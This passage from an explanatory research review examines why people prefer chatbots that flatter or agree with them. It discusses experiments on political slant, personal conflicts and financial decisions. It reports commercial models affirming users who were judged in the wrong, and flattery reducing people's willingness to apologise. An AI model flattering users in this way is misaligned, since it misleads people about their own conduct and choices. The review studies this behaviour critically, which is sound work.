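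This does not contradict Rathje and colleagues, because a slanted answer differs from flattery. Participants in the slant study read answers to general questions without telling the chatbot their views, so it did not praise them for those views. A Democrat who read the Alibaba model's answer may have received agreement, but not the personal validation that people enjoyed in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. The slant study also offered a neutral alternative, which those experiments lacked. A person could easily like neutral answers best, agreement second and contradiction least, which would fit both sets of results.

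However, Hall's result may overstate how much people prefer neutral answers, because the participants judged for themselves which answers were slanted. Rathje and colleagues found that people tend to regard a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased, so some of Hall's participants may have both liked an answer and called it unslanted because it matched their own view.

This explanation is incomplete, because participants did notice slant in their own direction. Harrison reports that Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, and Republicans saw one in all eight. People may notice slant more easily when they have been asked to look for it and can compare two answers side by side, which they cannot do in a conversation with a single chatbot.

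Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested a more direct remedy by instructing models to take a neutral stance. The models then used more words such as "balance" and "complex". Participants found these answers less biased and of higher quality, and said they were more likely to trust them and to consider using the model. This is better evidence than comparing answers by their perceived slant, because the researchers chose which answers were meant to be neutral.

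Even so, this is mostly evidence that people dislike a slant towards the other side. Most participants thought the models' ordinary answers leaned left, so for Republicans, the neutral version removed a slant towards the opposing party. Republicans approved, but so would a person who only wanted agreement. Democrats are more informative because they had to give up answers that leaned their way. Polarization Research Lab notes that perceived slant fell most among Republicans, and the researchers report a modest increase in Republicans' interest in using the models again. The evidence that people will give up a slant in their own favour is therefore weaker than the evidence that they dislike a slant against them.

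The study's questions mostly concerned values, where a balanced answer is often appropriate. People might not welcome balance when the facts are clear. Hall gives the example of an early version of Google's Gemini, which would not say whether Elon Musk's posting of memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Neutrality can also be unpopular because, Hall suspects, some users will mistake a plain statement of facts for bias.

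### What readers ask an AI to change

What people say about quality may differ from what they choose to read. In *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) built a news app to measure what people chose. The app used OpenAI's models to rewrite articles from the Associated Press, a news agency. Readers could move sliders to make every article more entertaining, simpler, more positive or more negative, one change at a time.

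Some readers also had a slider for politics. In one story about Musk's cuts to the US government, the conservative version described "thoughtful concerns" about "ambitious" reforms, while the liberal version stressed criticism of their "potential overreach". All versions were meant to keep the same core facts, and the researchers' checks found that they nearly always did. Other readers instead had a "Facts Only" option that removed opinions and loaded words. For ten days, participants earned a dollar each day they read at least three articles, but nothing for using the sliders.

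| Version of the news | Share of reading time, group offered political versions (747 readers) | Share of reading time, group offered Facts Only (718 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (the starting setting) | 37% | 18% |
| Liberal | 17% | Not offered |
| Conservative | 8% | Not offered |
| Facts Only | Not offered | 46% |
| All others | 38% | 36% |

The liberal version was more popular partly because the sample contained more Democrats. Democrats spent 24% of their time on the liberal version, and Republicans spent 25% of theirs on the conservative one. Hardly anyone used the slider to see how the other side would tell a story, even though it made this easy. People who don't vote spent only 8% of their time on the political versions, compared with 27% among voters. This fits the identity account, since politics presumably matters less to how non-voters see themselves, although they may also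 be less sure of their views.

No reader had both options, so the 46% and 25% figures don't show that readers like plain facts about twice as much as their own side's slant. When the researchers advertised the app to another 5,005 people, the two options were about equally attractive: 9.4% downloaded the version with political rewriting and 9.7% the version with Facts Only, compared with 6.8% for an app with no sliders.

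In the table, readers who had no political versions to choose from did not read much more entertaining or simplified news. They seem to have spent the time they would have given to political versions on Facts Only, along with some of the time they would have given to the regular version. Chopra and colleagues offer an explanation based on Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, in which people think news that matches their views is more accurate. A Democrat who chooses the liberal version and one who chooses Facts Only might then both be looking for the truth.

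That explanation is possible, but the data also fit another. Some readers may have wanted their own side's version and settled for the Facts Only version because it was not the other side's. Letting some readers choose between their own side's version and Facts Only could have distinguished these explanations.

The name "Facts Only" may also have attracted people, since few readers want to see themselves as avoiding facts. The rewritten articles were different from the regular ones, but not dramatically so. In blind comparisons between the two, only about 70% of raters could tell which was the Facts Only version, when guessing would have given 50%. Evidence from the control group, whose readers received a single version of the news without knowing that others existed, suggests that the label was not the only attraction. Readers in this group who had complained beforehand that the news was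 too opinionated used the app more if they happened to receive Facts Only.

The control group's results also show why reading time is a poor guide to satisfaction. After the payments stopped, its members spent about the same time on each version of the news, but those who received negative or politically slanted news were less satisfied.

Readers in the study by Chopra and colleagues deliberately chose in advance how they wanted their news, while participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues reacted to a conversation they had just had. The same person might set her news app to Facts Only in the morning and enjoy being told that she is right about immigration in the evening. The settings people choose partly reflect the kind of reader they want to be, which may also involve identity, since a person can be proud of being fair-minded. We therefore can't infer an accuracy motive just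 from a preference for neutral news, or an identity motive just from a preference for agreement.

In both studies, a friendly slant without selected facts did little to change what people thought. The news app varied the wording of articles but kept the facts nearly constant. Access to the customised news had no detectable effect on political polarisation or on knowledge of the news, even though many readers chose their own side's version. In the conversations that Rathje and colleagues studied, which chatbot people talked to affected their attitudes only when the chatbots supplied facts. The comparison is loose because the researchers measured different things over different periods.

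## Experiments on personal conflicts and advice

Nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked an AI for relationship advice, according to a survey that *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* cites. People's view of their own character often matters in these conversations, though party loyalty rarely does. If the host wronged her brother by leaving him out, she may be less considerate than she thought. She also has a practical reason to want the truth, since a mistake could damage the relationship. She may also be upset enough to want comfort.

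In experiments on conversations about personal conflicts and advice, people again preferred flattering assistants to critical ones. They also preferred flattering assistants to neutral ones, a comparison that Rathje and colleagues did not make in their political experiments. People who chose the flattering assistant differed from the others mainly in feeling that it had understood them, and it is hard to say whether that feeling reflects an identity motive or an accuracy motive.

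### Flattery compared with disapproval

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often ordinary chatbots take the user's side. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On general questions about personal matters, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

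The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirms users' actions 49% more often than humans do, which Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives as "49 percent more likely". The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the forum posts was zero by design, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. On the general advice questions, a gap of 48 points would mean that the models endorsed the user about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as the human advisers.

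Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants read one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and imagined being its poster. Forum users had voted that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants did not know about the vote. They read a reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum, and then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute.

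In the third experiment of the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people talked to an assistant about one of their own quarrels over eight turns of live chat. The researchers showed them four examples and asked them to recall a similar quarrel. The examples were ambiguous, so that people's opinions could still change, and fairly minor, so that the conversation would not distress anyone. The flattering assistant endorsed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

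Participants rated the flattering assistant higher on every measure. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6 to 9% more and rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery in points on 7-point scales.

| What participants rated | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, human or AI label (801 people) | Live chat about a real quarrel (800 people) |
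|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Many people will apparently still consider returning to a chatbot that criticizes their conduct, provided it does so politely. In the live chat, the rise of 0.61 points in likelihood of returning was an increase of 13%, so the disapproving assistant must have averaged about 4.7 out of 7. That is above the midpoint of 4, even though this assistant had instructions to treat the user's conduct as morally unacceptable.

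Braden Hall and William Hart (2026) used a chatbot that challenged people more mildly in an experiment with 438 participants. Each participant picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's thinking, one challenged it and one was a popular model in its default state. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes the study in Korean.

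People who talked to the validating chatbot felt more drawn to it, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts further, which Hall and Hart interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. However, people also write more when defending themselves. If a chatbot asks the host whether one more guest would have spoiled the party, she may explain at length that her flat is small without reconsidering anything. Lee points out that the study did not measure whether anyone made a better decision.

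The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and effort. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' findings on commercial models and suggests that default assistants already provide most of the enjoyment that flattery can.

### Did flattery change people's judgment?

In the live chat, users of the flattering assistant rated themselves 25% more in the right than users of the disapproving one did (about 5.2 compared with 4.1 out of 7). They were also about 10% less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. In the messages participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

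Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery makes people focus more narrowly on themselves. Their flattering assistant was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. If an assistant tells a host only that small parties are reasonable, for example, she has no new reason to think about how her brother felt.

These experiments compared an assistant that flattered participants with one that criticized them. No control group went without advice, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of flattery from the effect of disapproval. If the live-chat participants would have rated themselves 5 out of 7 without advice, then flattery would have barely changed their ratings, and most of the difference between the groups would come from people accepting the criticism. If they would have rated themselves 4, almost all of the difference would come from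 flattery.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional experiment with 1,099 people to check whether flattery from an assistant lowers people's satisfaction with their social lives by worsening their view of the people in them. They found no sign of this. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the flattering assistant did not blame the other person more than users of a neutral one did, and they were no less able or willing to see that person's perspective.

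The simplest explanation of both results is that much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from disapproval making people doubt themselves. But Cheng and colleagues had also noticed that people often take neutral replies as approval. If so, the neutral assistant might also have made users feel more in the right, which would hide an effect of flattery. The two studies also asked about different things, and the host can become surer that she was right to keep her party small without blaming her brother for being hurt.

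All these measures are judgments or intentions, except the messages, which nobody sent. People sometimes act on a chatbot's advice about their lives. Lee cites a South Korean government survey that included 449 people who had used AI for mental health or counselling. Of these, 17.8% said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey did not measure how flattering the advice was, or how many would have made the same decision without it.

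### Changing the tone and the label

Disapproval is often less friendly than approval, so participants might have been reacting to tone. The first experiment with imagined disputes used both warm and plain replies. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to repair the relationship, how they rated the reply's quality or whether they would use the chatbot again.

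The exception was trust in the assistant's integrity, which flattery raised less when the reply was warm. Warmth may make a flatterer seem slightly insincere, or make a critic seem kinder and therefore more honest. The result was only just statistically significant, so it may also be due to chance.

This makes rudeness a poor explanation for the preference. If people had only disliked a cold manner, a friendly greeting should have made the disapproving reply more popular, and it didn't. But even the friendliest disapproving reply told people they were in the wrong, so the test doesn't show whether they would have accepted a gentler verdict, such as "I can see why you did it, but he may have felt forgotten".

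In the second experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though AI had written all the replies and the wording was identical. People who believed a human had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher and its author's integrity 1.09 points higher. They were also more willing to return to the same source, but flattery made both groups feel about equally right and about equally unwilling to make amends.

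Participants trusted the supposed human more but were no more persuaded, which does not fit the accuracy account well. If people treat agreement as evidence that they behaved well, agreement from a source they trust more should persuade them more. Perhaps flattery has some of its effect whether or not people trust the source, much as empty praise from a computer pleased participants in the experiment by Fogg and Nass. The evidence is limited because each combination of reply and label had only about 200 participants, too few to rule out a modest difference in persuasion.

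### When flattery seems objective

Participants often called the flattering assistant "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment with human and AI labels, flattery also had a stronger effect on people who considered their adviser objective. The host may believe that she asked an impartial outsider who sided with her.

If so, the accuracy motive could explain her preference. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to see their adviser as objective, so cause and effect could run the other way. A participant who already felt sure of being right would have found it easy to call an adviser objective because it agreed. Participants also found both kinds of reply equally neutral, so believing that the flattering adviser was neutral cannot explain why they preferred it.

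The trust ratings are better evidence for the accuracy account, because they did differ. People rated the flattering assistant as more competent and more honest, as the account predicts if users judge a source by whether it agrees with them. But people who enjoy a conversation may rate the assistant highly on everything. To separate trust from general liking, researchers could tell participants which assistant had given better advice in the past and see whether they preferred that one.

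### Flattery compared with neutrality

Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral assistant, so their results might mean only that people dislike being condemned. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people and included a neutral assistant in four of them.

In one of these studies, 391 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on and discussed it with either a flattering or a neutral assistant. They then rated the support they received.

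| Type of support | Advantage of the flattering assistant over the neutral one (d) |
|---|---|
| Esteem: validation and recognition of one's strengths | 0.73 |
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.54 |
| Certainty: confidence and clarity about what to do next | 0.39 |
| Informational: practical advice and new perspectives | 0.07 (not statistically significant) |

The last row is surprising because informational support included new perspectives, which the neutral assistant was meant to offer. Participants may have cared more about the practical advice, or they may not have noticed that the flattering assistant left out arguments they had never heard.

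Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people to test whether the appeal lasts. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, while a fourth group used no assistant. The researchers chose topics where the user's plan was questionable and automatic approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone and neglecting sleep.

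Users of the flattering assistant consistently found their conversations more helpful than users of either alternative did. They also felt better afterwards and intended more strongly to follow the advice. At the end of the trial, they still preferred friends and family to the assistant as a source of personal advice, but by less than users of the neutral assistant did. The difference between these two groups was small, at 0.37 points on a 7-point scale (d = 0.19), but it appeared early and lasted throughout the trial.

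The flattering assistant's advantage had not shrunk by the twelfth conversation, so novelty is an unlikely explanation. However, the benefit was limited to the conversations themselves, and users of the flattering assistant were no happier in general than users of the other two.

In the last study, 500 people had three exchanges with each of three unlabelled assistants, then picked one to continue with. They chose the flattering assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for an even split. The order in which people tried the assistants made no detectable difference.

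The other two assistants received 25.0% and 20.4% of the choices. These shares are calculated from the reported chi-square statistic of 103.35, which measures how far the three counts are from an even split. Because 273 people chose the flattering assistant, the other 227 must have split into groups of 125 and 102 to produce that value. The statistic does not show which of the two assistants came second, but each attracted fewer than half as many people as the flattering one.

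The flattering assistant would probably have beaten the neutral one even without a third option, because it won more than half the choices. If everyone who chose the challenging assistant had chosen the neutral one instead, the flattering assistant would still have won by 273 to 227. This is the best evidence so far that active agreement adds to an assistant's appeal in personal conversations, and that people aren't just avoiding contradiction.

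This is still a modest majority. Of the 500 participants, 227 preferred not to be flattered and would not get their first choice if a company gave everyone the flattering assistant. Three exchanges are also very few, and a person might enjoy flattery at first but grow tired of it by the tenth reply, although the trial's ratings suggest that this is uncommon.

### Feeling understood

Ibrahim and colleagues asked people why they had chosen their assistant. Those who picked the flattering one were much more likely than the others to say it "understood me best". They were also more likely than those who picked the challenging one to say it was easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice.

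The groups did not differ in how often they gave "most useful advice" as a reason for their choice. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people did not choose the flattering assistant for the quality of its advice, but the result does not show that. If 40% of each group had named useful advice, it would have mattered to many people in every group. The finding rules out only that usefulness was a more common reason for choosing flattery than for other choices. People may also not know why they chose as they did, or may prefer saying "it understood me" to admitting "it said I was right".

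The three-week trial gives similar evidence without asking people for their reasons. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate step. Feeling understood accounted for about 59% of flattery's effect on where people wanted to seek advice, perceived helpfulness for 48% and good mood for 34%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the explanations overlap. Someone who feels understood will probably also find the conversation helpful and leave it in a better mood.

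Mediation analysis can mislead because the researchers controlled which assistant people used but not whether they felt understood. People who liked an assistant for some other reason may have said that it understood them. But the result agrees with the reasons people gave in the study of choices, and because the two methods have different weaknesses, together they are more convincing than either alone.

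The feeling also grew over the three weeks, and it grew faster among users of the flattering assistant. None of the assistants kept any memory of earlier conversations, so the growth could not have come from the assistants learning more about their users over time. Users may have become better at explaining themselves, or fonder of the assistant.

The flattering assistant did best at emotional and esteem support, which people say they want mainly from people close to them. In the first of the five studies, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They rated emotional support (d = 0.77) and esteem support (d = 0.64) as much more important from a person, and information as equally important from both.

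A chatbot used for personal advice therefore competes with friends more than with search engines. In another study, 592 people discussed a situation with a flattering or neutral assistant and then imagined raising it with a friend, romantic partner or relative. Those who had talked to the flattering assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were somewhat larger when the analysis excluded people who imagined talking to a romantic partner.

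In the trial, users of the neutral assistant rated the people in their lives 0.56 points higher than the assistant on how well they felt understood. Among users of the flattering assistant, the gap was 0.13 points. This smaller gap may be due as much to how rarely friends listen without interrupting as to the chatbot itself.

A user can feel understood without being told that she is right. If the assistant tells the host, "You wanted a calm evening, and you worried that your brother would argue with your father", she may feel thoroughly understood. It could then add, "I still think you should have invited him." The existing experiments can't show whether users would like such an assistant as much as a flattering one, because none of them varied understanding separately from agreement.

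The neutral assistant may have been at a disadvantage here, because someone who has just explained why she is hurt could easily take a balanced list of perspectives as a sign that the assistant wasn't listening. An experiment could test this by having the assistant restate the user's reasons accurately and then agree, stay neutral or disagree. If people liked all three versions about equally, it would mean they wanted to be understood, and companies could provide that without flattery.

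### Self-image, accuracy or comfort?

In theory, the identity account fits personal conflicts well. Being a good sister is as much a part of someone's identity as being a Democrat, and criticism of how she treated her brother threatens it directly. Of the four kinds of support participants rated, the flattering assistant had its largest advantage in esteem. But an assistant told to affirm people will naturally score well on esteem, so the rating shows that participants noticed the praise, but not that they returned because of it.

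In the three-week trial, users of the flattering assistant were not noticeably more likely than users of the neutral one to rate themselves above the average person (d = 0.06). Flattery did raise such ratings in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues. This difference is not a serious problem for the identity account, because users could prefer flattery for sparing them from thinking worse of themselves, even if it doesn't improve their self-image.

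Experiments that varied how much a conversation threatens someone's self-image would provide more convincing evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues found no detectable difference in the preference for flattery between the topics people chose to discuss. If people preferred flattery mainly to protect a moral self-image, the preference might be stronger among those who had hurt someone than among those deciding about a job. However, with 500 people spread over many topics, only a large difference would have been detectable, and some people care as much about being competent at work as about being kind.

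The accuracy account is less convincing here than in theory. It predicts that agreement makes people surer of their opinions, as in the speed-limit example, but in the three-week trial, users of the flattering assistant felt no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one. They evidently liked the agreement without treating it as strong evidence. In the shorter study, however, people said the flattering assistant made them more confident about what to do next, so agreement may help people act even when it does not change what they believe.

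The reasons people gave in the study of choices also count against it. After trying all three assistants, people who praised their assistant's objectivity had more often picked the challenging one. People who chose mainly for objectivity therefore seem to have preferred the assistant that argued with them. Some of those who chose the flattering assistant may have known that it was not the most objective and preferred it anyway.

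The experiment by Hall and Hart suggests something similar. Participants felt they learned more from the challenging chatbot but were less keen to use it again. People who wanted above all to reach the right conclusion should be keener to return to the chatbot that taught them more. Unless the participants thought what they had learned was wrong or no longer needed advice, they must have wanted something else more. But each participant used only one chatbot, so nobody knowingly gave up learning for enjoyment.

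Comfort and ease explain several results that the other accounts don't. Someone who has quarrelled with her brother, for example, may want to feel better before she wants to know who was right. People called the flattering assistant easy to talk to and felt better after using it. Rathje and colleagues found that validation made political conversations enjoyable too, even without supporting facts.

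Feeling understood is compatible with all of these explanations. The host may value it because it soothes her, or because an adviser who understands her situation is more likely to give good advice, which is an accuracy motive. Or she may feel understood only when the assistant sees her as she sees herself, which is an identity motive. Swann's research on people with a low opinion of themselves suggests a way to distinguish the identity motive from comfort. If a user who thinks she is a bad sister feels better understood by an assistant that agrees that she is than by one that reassures her, then comfort cannot be what makes her feel understood.

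## Experiments that compare topics and put something at stake

A wrong answer about savings or taxes can cost a user money, so the accuracy motive should matter more in such decisions than in conversations about politics or family quarrels, and flattery should appeal less. Conlon and Schwardmann tested chatbots on decisions of this kind and found that participants did not want more flattery than an ordinary chatbot already gives. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people preferred flattering assistants, but much of the difference in results comes from what each experiment compared flattery with.

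### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each completed ten tasks drawn at random from a set of 30. Conlon and Schwardmann took the set from earlier work by other economists, so they could not be suspected of picking tasks to suit a result. Some tasks have a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depend on the participant's values, such as deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. In most tasks, the choice could affect somebody's pay.

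One task was to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock-market fund for a year. Participants first pressed a button to show which of the two they favoured (their "leaning"). They then decided either straight away or after chatting for about three minutes with a default chatbot or a more flattering one. Each person went through all three conditions over the ten tasks, in random order. The more flattering chatbot had the same instructions as the default one, plus an instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

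Suppose that without a chat, people leaning towards the fund put $700 into it on average, and people leaning towards savings put in $300. The gap between the two groups is $400. If chatting widens the gap, choices diverge, which is what one would expect if each group heard mainly reasons to go further in its own direction. If chatting narrows the gap, choices converge. (In the May 2026 version of their paper, Conlon and Schwardmann called this "depolarization".)

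Across all the tasks, the default chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet chatting with it narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 that separated them without a chat. In the savings example, the gap would shrink from $400 to about $315.

Of 249 surveyed experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices diverge, and only 10.0% expected convergence as large as the experiment found. The experts answered questions about sycophancy before questions about decisions, which may have made them more pessimistic.

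On average, 77% of the arguments raised by the more flattering chatbot supported the participant's leaning, compared with 62% for the default chatbot. People who talked to the more flattering chatbot ended up about as far apart as people who had no chat, so the extra flattery removed the convergence seen with the default chatbot but did not produce any clear divergence.

Two conversations about the same game illustrate the difference. Three strangers each had $3 and secretly chose how much to put into a shared fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.2 and divided equally. One participant, who was leaning towards contributing little, told the default chatbot that they usually trusted people. The chatbot called this instinct generous and suggested a moderate contribution as a compromise, but also pointed out that givers would get back only 40 cents of each dollar they put in. The participant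 put in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning put in nothing after talking to the more flattering chatbot, which praised past experience as "a valuable guide".

### Why people moved away from their leaning

The chats seem to have helped by providing information. On tasks with a correct answer, participants' errors were about 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the default chatbot than after no chat. Choices also converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts, but not in longer ones, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation.

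This is puzzling because arguments for a participant's leaning and arguments against it were about equally strongly linked to the final choice, in opposite directions. The default chatbot gave more arguments in favour, so it should have pushed people further towards their original leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a chatbot to take their side and adjust for this. Employers do something similar with job references, treating mild praise as a warning because most references are glowing. A user who expects strong support may likewise take a few objections as a reason to think again.

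The savings example shows how their model works. Ann thinks the best amount to put into the fund is $700, and Beth thinks it is $300. The chatbot's honest estimate is $500, but it shifts its advice by $100 towards each user's opinion, so it recommends $600 to Ann and $400 to Beth. Both expect a shift of $100, correct for it and arrive at $500. If each gives the chatbot's estimate a weight of 20% and her own opinion 80%, Ann invests $660 (0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × 500) and Beth invests $340. The gap between them falls from $400 to $320, even though the chatbot shifted its advice towards what each already thought.

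If the chatbot instead shifts its advice by $300 without their knowing, it recommends $800 to Ann and $200 to Beth. They still undo only $100, so Ann concludes that its unshifted advice is $700 and Beth that it is $300. Each thinks this advice matches her original view, and the gap stays at $400. This resembles what happened with the more flattering chatbot. If Ann and Beth knew the shift was $300, they would undo all of it and again invest $660 and $340.

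In general, let g be the gap before the chat, w the weight users give the chatbot, b its actual shift towards each user and e the shift they expect. The chat then changes the gap by

w × [2(b − e) − g].

Flattery enters the formula only through b − e, the part users do not expect. Choices diverge only if this part is more than half the original gap, or over $200 in the example. In the full model, users also give less weight to a chatbot whose slant is hard to predict, because they cannot tell how much to correct for.

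Some evidence supports this account. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations after talking to the default chatbot, compared with 0.10 for those who used it less. Conlon and Schwardmann interpret this as a sign that experienced users know how much flattery to expect. However, regular users also rated the chats as more useful, so they may just have given the chatbot's advice more weight, which would also narrow the gap according to the formula. Asking users how much slant they expect would be a more direct test.

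Flattery might also make criticism easier to accept. Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether objections had more influence in conversations where the chatbot also gave more support, and found no sign that they did. But the test was correlational, and it counted supporting arguments rather than compliments. Users might still accept an objection more readily if the chatbot first says something like "you've clearly thought hard about this."

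A team at MIT is running an experiment that could help answer this. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, the researchers separate "numerical" flattery, in which the AI moves its answer closer to what the user believes, from "verbal" flattery, which consists of praise, reassurance and tone. They vary both in decisions with economic consequences, and ask participants how confident they were at the start and how far they recognised the flattery. The team has not yet announced results.

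### Users did not want extra flattery

Participants rated how useful and enjoyable each chat was on five-point scales. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot again, knowing that the chatbots might differ in style but not knowing how. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a randomly chosen 1% of participants.

| What participants reported | Average | Effect of the more flattering instructions | Effect of using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o |
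|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanting the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

Extra flattery lowered enjoyment and demand very slightly, and the drop in demand could be due to chance. The experiment gives stronger evidence that flattery didn't increase enjoyment, because with about 10,000 conversations it would have detected even a small rise. Participants also clearly preferred the newer model, so they could tell chatbots apart when the difference mattered to them.

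The extra flattery reassured people, but they did not like the chatbot any better for it, which is a problem for the idea that users mainly want confirmation. The more flattering chatbot made people surer of their initial leaning than they would have been without a chat, and the default chatbot did not. On tasks without a correct answer, the more flattering chatbot also made people more certain that they had chosen what was best for them. The accuracy motive offers a simple explanation for why they did not like it better, because it gave fewer facts and mentioned the right answer less often.

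However, the more flattering chatbot was only mildly flattering. Research assistants read 160 of the conversations and rated the chatbots from 1 (very critical) to 9 (very flattering). The default chatbot averaged about 5.4, and the more flattering one scored about 0.7 points higher. More praise might have pleased people or put them off.

Because the experiment had no challenging or neutral chatbot, it also shows only that people do not want more flattery than the default provides, not that they dislike flattery. Suppose a user's liking for a chatbot rises with the amount of flattery up to some point and then falls. If she likes the more flattering chatbot slightly less than the default one, her favourite amount must be less than the more flattering one provides, but it could be close to the default or well below it. Finding out which would require testing less flattering chatbots.

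Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have matched their models to the level of flattery users prefer. They compared 102 other models and found no upward trend in flattery since 2024. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but none was as flattering as their more flattering chatbot. These findings are consistent with their suggestion, but also with companies avoiding extra flattery because of bad publicity, or with similar training methods happening to produce similar models.

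Extra flattery also added little in other studies with a default chatbot. Naveed and Fain report a similar result for everyday tasks, and people in Hall and Hart's experiment on relationship problems liked the default chatbot about as much as the validating one.

### When people wanted a chatbot at all

Before each of the first nine decisions, participants also said whether they would rather discuss that task with an AI or save the conversation for a later task. The total number of conversations stayed the same, so the answers show where people thought a chatbot would help most. They chose to chat more often in tasks with a correct answer and in complex tasks, and less often in tasks involving moral choices or other players' strategies. They later rated the chats they had asked for as more useful and more enjoyable.

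This suggests that people look for information when they choose what to discuss. Someone who wanted a chatbot mainly for moral reassurance would have saved it for deciding whether to share money with a stranger. But a participant who intends to keep all the money might avoid the chatbot to protect her self-image, because it could make her feel guilty. The moral tasks also involved small sums and anonymous strangers, so they are a poor guide to whether people want advice about hurting a brother.

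### Agreement with and without compliments

Users may also object to flattery that is too obvious. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested this with 224 Americans who discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. They chose the topic because opinion was fairly evenly split and had little to do with party politics. Each chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Half the chatbots then adapted to that opinion, and the other half kept giving both sides. Within each half, some were complimentary and others kept a neutral, professional tone.

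Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, including whether its messages seemed insincere and whether it was pretending just to please its users.

| Tone of the chatbot | Authenticity when it adapted to the user (1 to 7) | Authenticity when it stayed balanced (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the neutral-toned chatbot seem more authentic and the complimentary one less so. Sun and Wang estimate that, through these effects on authenticity, agreement raised trust in the neutral chatbot and lowered it in the complimentary one.

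Those estimates cover only the part of trust that depends on authenticity. Whatever the chatbot's tone, participants also felt less irritated and looked for fewer flaws when it adapted to their opinion, and this went with higher trust. For the complimentary chatbot, this effect opposes the one through authenticity, so people might find a chatbot that praises and agrees with them a little fake and still trust it as much as a balanced one.

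The comments help to explain the pattern. Twenty-six participants who talked to the complimentary, agreeing chatbot expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man whose neutral-toned chatbot had agreed with him did not think it was programmed to do so, and wrote, "I think I was making good points". On the accuracy account, agreement raises trust only if it seems to depend on whether the user is right. Compliments appear to have undermined that impression, while a neutral tone preserved it. But the man's comment also fits the identity account, because winning an argument on merit is flattering.

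The experiment was small, with about 56 people per chatbot, and the difference between the two tones was only just statistically significant. But it fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that flattery raised trust in a chatbot's integrity less when the reply was warm, and the two results together are somewhat more convincing than either alone. Neither shows that people enjoy such chatbots less, since they may happily use one they consider slightly insincere.

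### Debate topics assigned at random

If participants choose what to discuss, differences between topics may come from differences between the people who chose them. Someone who chooses to discuss a painful quarrel may want more comfort than someone who chooses a job offer. Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear difference between topics, but they let participants choose among their own personal concerns.

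Assigning topics at random avoids this problem. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, gave each of 1,000 people in the UK one of five debate topics: taxes on the rich, quotas for women in leadership, limits on hate speech, animal research and space exploration. They also randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the proposal. It kept to this position whatever the participant thought, so chance determined whether the two agreed.

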